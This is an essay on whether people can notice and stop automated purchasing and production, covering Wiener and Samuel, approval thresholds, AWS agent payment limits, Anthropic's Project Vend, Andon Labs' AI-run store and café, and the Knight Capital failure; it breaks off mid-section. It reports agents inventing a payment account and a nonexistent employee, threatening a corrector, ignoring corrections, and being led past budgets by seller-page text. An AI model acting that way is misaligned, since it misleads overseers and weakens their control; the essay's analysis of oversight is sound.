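# Human Control over Automated Buying and Production, and Whether Machine Instructions Can Be Reversed

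## The claim that people instruct machines and can stop them

Automated buying and production means letting software decide what a firm orders, what it makes and when, without a person approving each step. For example, a supermarket's stock system reorders milk as the shelves empty, and a factory's planning program schedules the presses and buys the metal they need. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. It defines an automated system as one that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers artificial intelligence and machine-to-machine transactions, where software acts for both buyer and seller.

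People who worry about where automated buying and production will lead are usually told that people gave the software its instructions and can stop or change it whenever they like. This argument is at least as old as the electronic computer. Able engineers have defended it, and much of it is correct.

### Some terms

A steel shelving factory, for example, uses 20 tonnes of sheet steel a day, and its suppliers need ten days to deliver. The manager therefore tells the ordering software to place a new order whenever stock falls to 260 tonnes, enough for the wait plus three days' reserve. That stock level is the reorder point. The rule is a standing instruction, which a person gives once and under which the machine then makes many decisions without further approval. The firm is the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the machine acts.

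Article 7 of the Model Law treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. If a firm's software orders far too much steel, the order still counts as the firm's. The rule determines who is responsible for the purchase, but it does not establish whether anyone at the firm could have prevented it.

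Stopping a machine also differs from reversal, because it prevents the next action without undoing the effects of earlier ones. A manager who switches off a purchasing program on Tuesday prevents Wednesday's order but does not cancel Monday's.

Economists divide purchases into intermediate and final demand. Steel that a factory buys to make shelves is intermediate demand, and shelves that a household buys for its own garage are final demand. Customers might keep control even where managers lose it, because if people stop buying shelves, the factory should stop buying steel. This requires the chain of purchases to end with a person. It does not in Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", whose activity has drifted out of human control, or in Andrew Critch's "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and need no input from outside.

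### Two claims in one

The strongest form of this reassurance is that a firm that automates its buying has, if anything, more control than before, because software has no wants. The steel program orders steel because one person wrote a rule and another filled in the numbers. The firm owns the computer, holds the passwords, pays the electricity bill and signs the contracts with suppliers. Its manager can lower the reorder point the same day or shut the program off altogether. A human purchasing clerk might argue, work slowly, or leave for a competitor with the supplier list, but the program will not.

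This argument holds that machines do only what people told them to do, and that people can therefore stop or change them at will. The second claim does not follow from the first, and either can be true without the other. Someone who mails an angry letter chose every word of it but cannot get it back out of the mailbox, while a rider can rein in a horse whose behavior nobody designed. Whether a person can halt a machine depends on how fast it acts, what the person knows and what would be lost by halting it, and tracing its instructions to their author does not settle these questions.

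Instructing a machine and being able to stop it are easy to confuse because they went together on older machines. A lathe operator sets the cut, watches the metal and keeps a hand near the switch. A standing instruction separates the two. The manager sets the reorder point in January and is doing something else in June, when a purchase goes wrong.

### Wiener's objection

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejects the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. Many people, he writes, take this view to mean that a man-made machine stays "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy". He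 complains that people had used it to dismiss Samuel Butler's warnings.

Butler, an English novelist, had raised the matter in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a partly joking letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed that people destroy every machine at once, and said that if this was impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Wiener thought the machines of Butler's day much less hazardous than later ones, since they supplied only power and did no thinking. But Butler's argument requires only that people can no longer manage without their machines, and steam engines were enough to make them dependent.

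Wiener makes two arguments of unequal strength. One is that machines can be original. An IBM checkers program learned from the record of past games by adjusting the weight it gave to various features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who programmed it. Wiener concludes that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. This conclusion is hasty, because the programmer could still have switched the computer off in the middle of a game, even though he could not foresee its moves or win.

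The other strand is about time, and it holds up much better. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it. Their criticism of the machine is then "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener gives the example of a driver who sees the danger and reaches for the brake only after the car has hit the wall. He also describes a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner learns too late that the bottles will not sell.

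Wiener compares this problem to locomotor ataxia. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because the muscles and tendons no longer signal the body's position. Wiener argues that ataxia can be as disabling as paralysis. People rely on feedback to correct their actions, and someone with full power to change a machine's course may lack the information that would give them a reason to do so. Most reassurances concern the off switch, but people in the steel factory also need purchasing reports to know when to use it.

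A year later, Wiener put the point more bluntly in the second edition of *Cybernetics*. He had often heard that learning machines pose no new danger "because we can turn them off when we feel like it", and he asked, "But can we?" To turn a machine off effectively, someone must know that the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that knowledge.

Wiener still saw value in manual controls. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he says he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He also grants the value of failsafe design, which makes a device break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of bursting, but he says engineers can do this only for dangers they already understand. He adds that people like to hand a risky decision to a device because the device will then take the blame. In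 a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger lay in "unwillingness to make decisions", whether from laziness or cowardice. By then he worried both that people would recognize a problem too late and that they would be unwilling to act even if they recognized it in time.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers machine had beaten, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of the reply. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel writes, and it has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. It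 does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from is hard to fault for the programs of 1960, and most of it applies to the steel factory today. The factory's software buys steel because people instructed it to keep the presses supplied, not because it wants steel. If it starts buying from a second supplier when the first runs late, that is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, derived from the same instruction. Under Samuel's account, people also remain responsible, as they do under the Model Law.

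In the phrase about subsidiary intentions, however, Samuel concedes more than he may have wished. A consequence can follow entirely from what people put in and still surprise them. Every theorem of geometry follows from the axioms, yet mathematicians needed centuries to find some of them. Today's large-scale machine learning fits his account even less well, because engineers who train a large neural network choose the data and the training procedure but do not write the rules the network ends up following.

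Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still holds this view, judging that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that the computer had done a great deal of good. This is evidence against any reading of Wiener on which disaster was close, but it is weak evidence about factories. Samuel notes in the same comment that the automatic factory, as Wiener imagined it, was "still not fully realized", so the most important test of Wiener's fears had not yet taken place.

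Samuel was right that a machine's instructions come from people, and Wiener was right that people may be unable to stop it in time. Their arguments mostly address different questions, since a machine without a will can still finish a task before anyone notices. Wiener made his case harder than necessary by accepting his opponents' assumption that people could control machines if machines were unoriginal. He therefore tried to prove that machines were original, but his best example, a car heading for a wall, does not need that proof because the car has no originality.

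### Holding the power and using it

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study people in firms and distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but a principal who knows much less than the subordinate will usually do better by approving whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

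Their model makes this exact. Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns enough to choose a project, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The principal's best project is worth *B*. The subordinate's favorite is worth, on average, a fraction α of that, so α measures how well their interests agree. Learning costs the principal *g*(*E*), which rises ever more steeply as *E* grows. The principal's expected payoff is

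*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers cases where the principal is informed and decides. The second covers cases where the principal is uninformed and approves the subordinate's choice. If, for illustration, *E* = 0.1 for a busy manager and *e* = 0.95 for a fast program, the manager makes the real decision 10 percent of the time and the program's choice goes through 85.5 percent of the time, although the manager could have overruled any of those choices.

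The same formula shows why a sensible firm would accept rubber-stamping. If α is 0.9, the firm collects about 87 percent of the best possible profit, before the cost of learning, compared with 10 percent if the manager decides alone. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinates, a program has no career to advance, but a standing instruction that captures the firm's interest imperfectly has the same effect as an α below one. The arrangement goes wrong when conditions have changed since January, lowering α, and the manager is no longer looking closely enough to notice.

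### What has to be true

Suppose a clerk at the shelving factory enters a large customer's order twice. The software registers demand that does not exist and starts buying steel to meet it. The manager "could stop it at will" only if all of the following are true.

1. Someone finds out in time. The software places the first surplus order on Monday. The manager reads the purchasing figures on Friday, and the steel mill starts cutting three days after it receives an order.

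2. Someone chooses to step in. The order looks large, but the software has been right for two years and may have caught a price rise early. If the manager overrides it, replacing its decision with a human one, and the presses then run short, everyone will know whose fault it was.

3. The system complies. A kill switch, which halts an automated system at once and cancels its open orders, has to reach everything that can buy. If the supplier's own software tops up the factory's stock under a separate contract, steel keeps arriving after the factory's program has gone dark. A more capable program, built to keep the presses supplied through any interruption, might work around a halt as it works around a late truck.

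4. The effects can be undone. Once the mill has cut the steel to the factory's width, few other buyers will want it. Nor can the factory escape the contract merely by pointing out that no human reviewed the order. The Model Law offers states an optional article that would release a buyer from a freak order, but only if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, as much. A double-sized order from a growing customer would seldom look that strange.

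5. The firm can bear the cost of stopping. With the program off, somebody has to plan purchases by hand. If the people who knew the suppliers have retired, the presses stand idle while others learn. This is Butler's trap on the scale of one building.

6. Rivals do not ruin the firm that stops. Say the factory goes back to having a person approve every order, and this adds two days and a little cost to each job. A competitor that stays automated quotes faster and cheaper. The factory was free to stop, and may find that it cannot afford to stay stopped.

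7. Ownership still commands the machines. Owning an asset confers the right to decide how to use it. Yet Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, which top executives may dominate, and that executives in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. Software adds another layer at the bottom. An owner's decision has to travel all the way down and still change what the factory buys.

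In each of these cases, the manager still has the formal power to stop the software, but that power can be useless if a single condition fails. A perfect kill switch does not help a manager who learns of the order after the mill has cut the steel. If the firm would go under without the program, the switch is also useless, even when reports are prompt and accurate.

People can sometimes keep control even when one condition fails, though, because another can make up for it. Finding out late does little harm if the mill accepts cancellations for a month. For the conditions that involve timing, Wiener's argument amounts to saying that the total time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and halt the machine must be shorter than the time until the effects become permanent. If the manager gets a report on Friday and takes a day to think it over, the process takes five days, but the mill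 allows only three. A daily report would shorten it to about two days, so the manager could use the same off switch in time.

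## How buying and production are handed to machines

How closely a manager has to watch a machine depends on how much the firm delegates to it. The shelving factory's software only checks whether the steel in stock has fallen to 260 tonnes. Other firms let software calculate the reorder point, schedule a whole factory's production, or spend a budget on whatever serves a goal.

### A rule for when to reorder

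The shelving factory's manager chose three days' reserve by feel. A textbook formula calculates the reserve from how much demand varies:

reorder point = *d* × *L* + *z* × σ × √*L*

In this formula, *d* is average daily demand and *L* is the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving the goods. The standard deviation σ measures how much daily demand typically differs from its average. The firm chooses the safety factor *z*.

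Suppose a wholesaler sells 40 kettles a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and its supplier delivers in nine days. The wholesaler expects to sell 40 × 9 = 360 kettles while it waits. With a safety factor of 1.65, it adds a reserve of 1.65 × 10 × 3 = 49.5, which brings the reorder point to about 410. The reserve grows only with the square root of the lead time (here, 3) because busy and slow days partly cancel out.

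If demand follows a bell curve, a safety factor of 1.65 means that about 95 percent of the time, the stock lasts until the delivery arrives. A factor of 2.33 raises this to 99 percent, but it also raises the reorder point to 430. Someone at the wholesaler has to decide whether running short once in 100 orders instead of once in 20 is worth holding 20 more kettles.

People also make choices here without noticing, such as using a formula that assumes the supplier always takes exactly nine days. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of two days, a fuller version of the formula gives a reorder point of about 500. A wholesaler that stays at 410 will then run short on more than one order in four, although its manager asked for one in 20.

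The machine has very little left to decide. A person has already chosen the product, the supplier and the quantity, say 800 kettles at a time. The software compares the stock count with a preset level and sends the order when stock falls that low. Anyone who can see the stock count knows whether an order will go out tonight and what it will contain.

### Letting software set the numbers

Nobody at a wholesaler with 30,000 products has time to revise 30,000 reorder points by hand whenever sales change, so firms let forecasting software do it. One of the oldest methods, exponential smoothing, mixes the latest day's demand into the previous forecast:

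new forecast = *a* × latest demand + (1 − *a*) × old forecast

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. A higher weight makes the forecast follow recent sales more closely but also makes it less steady.

Suppose the forecast is 40 kettles a day, the weight is 0.2, and a clerk's duplicate entry raises one day's recorded sales from 40 to 90. The new forecast is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. With the same reserve as before, the reorder point rises from about 410 to about 500. If the software buys 20 days' worth of demand at a time, it orders 1,000 kettles instead of 800. After five normal days the forecast has fallen back to about 43, but an order sent on the first evening still contains 200 kettles too many.

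At this stage people choose the smoothing weight, the acceptable risk of running short and which products the software covers, but no longer the reorder point. Their instruction is now something like "keep us in stock 95 percent of the time", which the software turns into numbers every night. A manager could still check an exponential smoothing calculation on paper. Newer forecasting programs use prices, promotions, holidays and weather, and fit thousands of internal values to past sales, so in practice a manager has to run the program to find out tomorrow's reorder point.

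### From forecasts to production schedules

A manufacturer also has to work out what materials it needs to fill its customers' orders, such as how much steel to buy for an order of shelving. Planning software does this calculation. The classic method, material requirements planning, spread through manufacturing in the 1970s. It works backwards from the date the finished goods are due.

For example, the shelving factory forecasts that it will need 2,000 shelving units at the end of week 10. Each unit has five shelves, so the software calculates a need for 10,000 shelves. It finds 3,000 in stock and schedules the other 7,000 for pressing. Assembly takes a week, so the shelves must be ready by the end of week 9. Pressing takes another week, so the steel must arrive by the end of week 8. Each shelf uses 4 kilograms of steel, so the factory needs 28 tonnes. Since the mill takes ten working days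 to deliver, the software schedules a steel order for the end of week 6. It runs the same calculation for posts, screws and cardboard boxes.

People still supply the bill of materials, which lists the parts of each product, and tell the software how long each stage takes. A planner usually approves the master schedule, which lists the finished goods to make each week. The software calculates an order for steel from the forecast, the stock count and many settings, some of which a colleague may have entered years ago, so nobody decides on the order directly.

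A small change in the forecast can also cause a larger change in material orders. If the forecast rises by 10 percent, to 2,200 units, the factory needs 11,000 shelves. It still has 3,000, so it must press 8,000. The steel order rises by 14 percent, to 32 tonnes, because the stock on hand has not grown with the forecast. A planner can trace the order back through the shelves to the forecast. In a large plant, though, the software may generate thousands of planned orders in a night, and planners mostly look at the ones it flags.

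Many firms therefore set an approval threshold, so that a person must approve transactions above a certain size or of a certain type. If steel costs $1,000 a tonne, a threshold of $30,000 lets the 28-tonne order go straight to the mill and holds the 32-tonne order for a buyer. The buyer can approve or reject the order, but sees only that it is slightly larger than usual. To judge it, the buyer would have to know why the forecast went up. If the software's settings split the same purchase into two 16-tonne deliveries, each falls below the threshold and no buyer reviews it.

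### Agents with a goal and a budget

Planning software chooses quantities and dates, but people have already specified the parts and normally the suppliers. A buying agent, which today usually runs on a large language model, also chooses the product and the seller. Its principal gives it only a goal, a budget and the categories of goods it may buy.

In November 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, opened its online store for business software to AI agents. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes how companies can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases a person must approve. Suppose a product manager asks an agent to build a company website that needs a login page. Many companies buy the sign-in service from an outside vendor. Before the change, the agent could find a suitable service but might have had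 to wait for someone's approval before deploying and testing it.

Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president responsible for the Marketplace, would let an agent try a sign-in service for free, or pay for a month's use, while it builds a working prototype. "You shouldn't have to approve that," he told Shao, since the product manager may not know which service to choose.

This is a good argument against one kind of approval. Requiring a signature from someone who cannot judge the purchase delays it without adding control, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, such a person will mostly approve whatever comes up. But the company may employ someone else who can judge it. If the purchase is a sign-in service, for example, the IT security team knows what to ask about how it handles passwords and personal data. Shao cites a June 2026 survey by the review platform G2, in which 39 percent of business software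 buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Companies are therefore slowed down most by an approval that comes from people who can judge the purchase.

Companies are also starting to use agents in that review. Adam Markowitz, who runs the compliance company Drata, says a single review can mean checking a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements. Drata's agent reads the vendor's documents and quotes the passage that supports each of its conclusions, so that a human reviewer can check its work. The reviewer still makes the decision, but the agent selects the evidence from documents the vendor supplied.

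Yanchyshyn makes each company responsible for setting limits on its buying agents. A company can require a human handoff for everything or let agents buy a certain category of products entirely on their own. He recommends letting agents buy on their own where a company is comfortable with it, because he thinks speed matters most at the moment. He also sells the service, and AWS earns more when customers buy faster.

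### Limits outside the model

A company could write the budget into the agent's instructions, as in "spend no more than $100". Language models usually follow such an instruction, but they can lose track of a running total, or text on a seller's page can lead them to exceed the limit. A limit is more reliable if it is enforced by a system that the agent has to go through and cannot rewrite.

AWS's *Create a payment session*, a page of technical documentation, describes how a company can let an agent it has built make payments. A developer opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum amount, for example 60 minutes and $100. The payment service tracks the agent's spending and denies any request that comes after the session expires or would exceed the maximum. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that AWS's own systems reject the request, not the language model.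 Under a $100 limit, an agent that has already spent $85 would be refused another $20, whatever its reasons for the payment.

Other controls apply to what the agent buys. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, reports that customers can write policies that determine which purchases need review. Sellers must register and pass AWS's usual checks before agents can buy from them, and agents' purchases go through the billing, budgets and controls that the customer's finance team already uses. Since December 2025, AWS (2025) has also let administrators require a purchase order before anyone subscribes to a product. A company can restrict purchases to permitted categories in the same way that it enforces a budget, if the purchase passes through a system that can identify the product. That system compares the listing with the company's policy and completes the order, refuses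 it or sends it to a person.

Some automated buying systems leave the final approval to a person. The Marketplace's shopping assistant, Agent Mode, asks a person to confirm the purchase at checkout, according to AWS vice president Julia Chen. The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments* describes a stricter process for shopping agents on merchants' websites, in which the buyer approves the exact items and the total, and AWS keeps a signed record of the approval that the agent cannot change.

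A spending limit doesn't provide that knowledge. An agent with a $100 limit can't spend more than that, but it may still waste $99. The Paypers describes one pricing scheme in which the seller charges by use, so the agent agrees to a maximum instead of a fixed price, and even the cost is unknown at the time of purchase.

The limit also applies to only one session. AWS offers developers a setting that creates or reuses sessions automatically, with a default cap. If a company's agent runs 50 times a day and each run gets a new $100 session, the company has authorized up to $5,000 a day, although the only figure anyone typed in was $100. AWS also provides a tool that lets an AI coding agent set up the payment system and the session. A firm that uses this tool without checking the result lets one machine set another's spending limit.

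Approval thresholds have a similar weakness, since they can miss large totals made up of small purchases. Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta told Shao that he expects agents to handle more small, frequent purchases with full autonomy, while deals of $1 million and above will always have a human in the loop. An agent that makes ten $400 purchases every working day spends about $1 million a year through 2,500 purchases that nobody reviews, although a person would have to approve a single contract for that sum. Firms that let agents make small purchases freely therefore need a monthly or yearly cap on spending across all sessions.

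### Project Vend

In the AWS cases, the agent buys something for a project that people are running. Several experiments have gone further and given an AI system a whole business to run, with the goal of making a profit.

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to restock and how to answer customers. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with Anthropic's staff on Slack. It ordered by email, but the email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and they also filled the shelves.

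Claudius did well at the narrowest part of the job, monitoring its stock and ordering more when products ran low, much as a reorder rule would. It also found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. Its business judgment was much worse. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It sold Coke Zero for $3 a can beside a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

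The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and Claudius bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid. A reorder rule would not have bought them unless someone had first added tungsten to the product list.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic still gave Claudius no means of payment, so it always had to check with a human before buying anything.

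Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour denied just over 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite Seymour's management. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so Seymour's approval added little to Claudius's own judgment.

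### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then moved from an office refrigerator to a shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna, which runs on a Claude model, was to operate the shop with two human employees. The founders therefore made the largest commitment themselves, $270,000 in rent over three years, and left almost everything else to Luna.

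The store, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on The New York Times, reports that Luna's task was to run the shop and make a profit. Luna found contractors, ordered the renovation, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and wrote an employee handbook. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna hired painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for credit. A buying agent that can borrow may be able to spend more than its principal gave it.

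Luna also chose the goods. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) mentions the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI among them. According to an employee cited by Spider's Web, Luna kept ordering candles in every size, scent and shape. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale in the shop. Errors in the work schedule closed the store for several days.

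*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the store's first two weeks, reports growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a book club. But bzh.life puts the early loss at about $13,000 and gives Luna's estimate that the store needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays that a reporter from the local news site SFGate found no customers there in September.

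In mid-April, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes Mona as in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers on its own, according to Fortune (2026).

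Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs's account of the first week's orders. The AI, Mona, bought 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh ingredients, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports takings of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659, in the first two weeks. "Boomed" overstates the results, since Daily Sabah put sales at just over $5,700 by early May, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

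None of these experiments included a comparable shop run by a person. Many new shops and cafés lose money, and people also buy stock that nobody wants. Both the companies and the journalists had reason to pick out the funniest mistakes. The results therefore cannot show whether the agents buy worse than people do, and newer models may well do better. The results are more useful as evidence of how people discover an agent's mistakes.

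### Which errors people caught

People prevented mistakes when an agent had to show them a plan before carrying it out. In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts, and Seymour canceled the plan. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.

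These catches depended on luck as well as procedure. The agents discussed their plans in Slack channels full of curious staff, one of whom happened to know about an obscure law. Anthropic's rule that a human must handle every purchase did not depend on luck in the same way, but it did not guarantee that the human would know about onion futures.

At Andon Market and the café, people generally found out about purchases when the goods arrived. The baristas told Mona that they could not cook the eggs. When Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they explained that the eggs would probably explode, which prevented a second mistake but not the purchase. They later put Mona's strangest orders on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". The seat covers and candles also reached the store before an employee could object. The schedule was easier to correct because it only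 governed future shifts. bzh.life reports that Luna had assigned too few people to a busy weekend and that the team got this changed by discussing it.

The payment card probably explains much of this difference, since Claudius could only request purchases, while Luna could make them. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents ran different businesses on different models. Still, even a sensible barista cannot refuse the order for eggs if they first hear about it from the delivery driver, after the purchase has been made.

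Agents did not always correct a mistake after being told about it. An Anthropic employee asked the agent Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius also referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service.

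Changing the procedure worked better. In the second phase, Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, in effect putting some narrow rules back into a broad goal. Prices and waiting times went up, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and describes it as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters.

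Andon Labs does not think that human checks of this kind make such businesses safe. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, states that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". According to Observer, the founders opened the store anyway because they believe AI-run shops are coming regardless, and they would rather be the first to run one, while monitoring every interaction.

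Andon Labs' own record only partly supports its view that the human in the loop is a mirage. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from the company's team. People also stopped an illegal contract and an unlawful wage offer. But this was a handful of small shops, watched by a whole company of specialists and by customers who enjoyed looking for faults. A chain of 1,000 such stores could not give each order that much attention. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in this view, because it advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" as its business.

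Andon Labs currently leaves some decisions to people. It employs the store's workers itself and guarantees their pay. Its launch post said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and added that this was true "for now," according to Fortune.

### What people know about the orders they authorize

As instructions widen from rules to goals, people know less about what they have authorized. Under the reorder rule, the wholesaler's manager can name every order that might go out tonight, because the software will either buy 800 kettles from one supplier or buy nothing. An agent with $100 and a catalog of 500 products that cost $50 each can buy any one product or any two different ones. Its principal has therefore authorized more than 125,000 possible baskets and has probably thought about very few of them.

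A narrow instruction can still carry more risk than a wide one. The reorder formula has no spending limit. If a fault makes the stock count read zero every night, the software will order 800 kettles every night until someone notices, whereas the agent has to stop at $100. A firm can let an agent choose goods freely and still strictly limit how much it spends. Andon Labs gave Luna both a wide choice and a large budget, a much bolder experiment than a $100 payment session.

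Owners have also delegated by goal for as long as they have hired managers. The owner of an ordinary café feels in control without knowing what the manager will order next week. But the owner relies on many assumptions that nobody has to state. A human manager who has seen the kitchen knows that the café cannot boil eggs, and would be embarrassed to have 120 of them delivered. Someone who gives the same goal to an agent does not know which of these assumptions it will follow, and Mona's owners discovered that it lacked one through the egg order.

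A machine given a broad enough goal also starts to write the standing instructions. Luna drew up the policies that its human employees had to follow. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and acted only after someone reminded it. Luna had written that policy itself, and Andon Labs had authorized it only in the sense that it had told Luna to run a shop.

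## Whether people notice in time to stop

The baristas in Stockholm learned about the 120 eggs when the eggs arrived. An automated system keeps acting while people find out about a problem, decide what to do and get the halt through to the machine, so each delay adds to the harm:

damage before a stop = rate of harmful action × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

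The owner of Wiener's bottle factory learns six months too late that production should have stopped. Wiener gave no quantities, but suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 4,000. The warehouse gains 6,000 unsold bottles a day, or 1,080,000 after 180 days. If the owner then takes a day to decide and the furnaces take another day to shut down, that adds only 12,000 bottles, or about 1 percent. A weekly stock count would help this owner much more than a faster off switch, because it would reveal the problem after 42,000 unsold bottles at most.

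The formula simplifies by assuming that the machine does harm at a steady rate. The firm may sell the first 6,000 bottles next month but go bankrupt because of the last 6,000. Some faults also speed up over time.

Financial markets provide the best evidence on these delays. For decades, firms there have used software that trades faster than any person can follow, and regulators have reconstructed some failures almost second by second.

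### Knight Capital

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1 of that year, a software fault made it trade erratically for 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

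The fault was in a program called SMARS, which took a customer's order and split it into smaller orders for the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders endlessly if anything switched it on.

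In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth server, the marker switched on Power Peg. SMARS turned the 212 small customer orders that went through the faulty code into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion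 of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff could have caught the problem before the market opened, since 97 automated e-mails had mentioned Power Peg by then, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account and knew almost immediately that something was wrong. Finding the cause took much longer because the account collected trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell which one was responsible. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the accounts' limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

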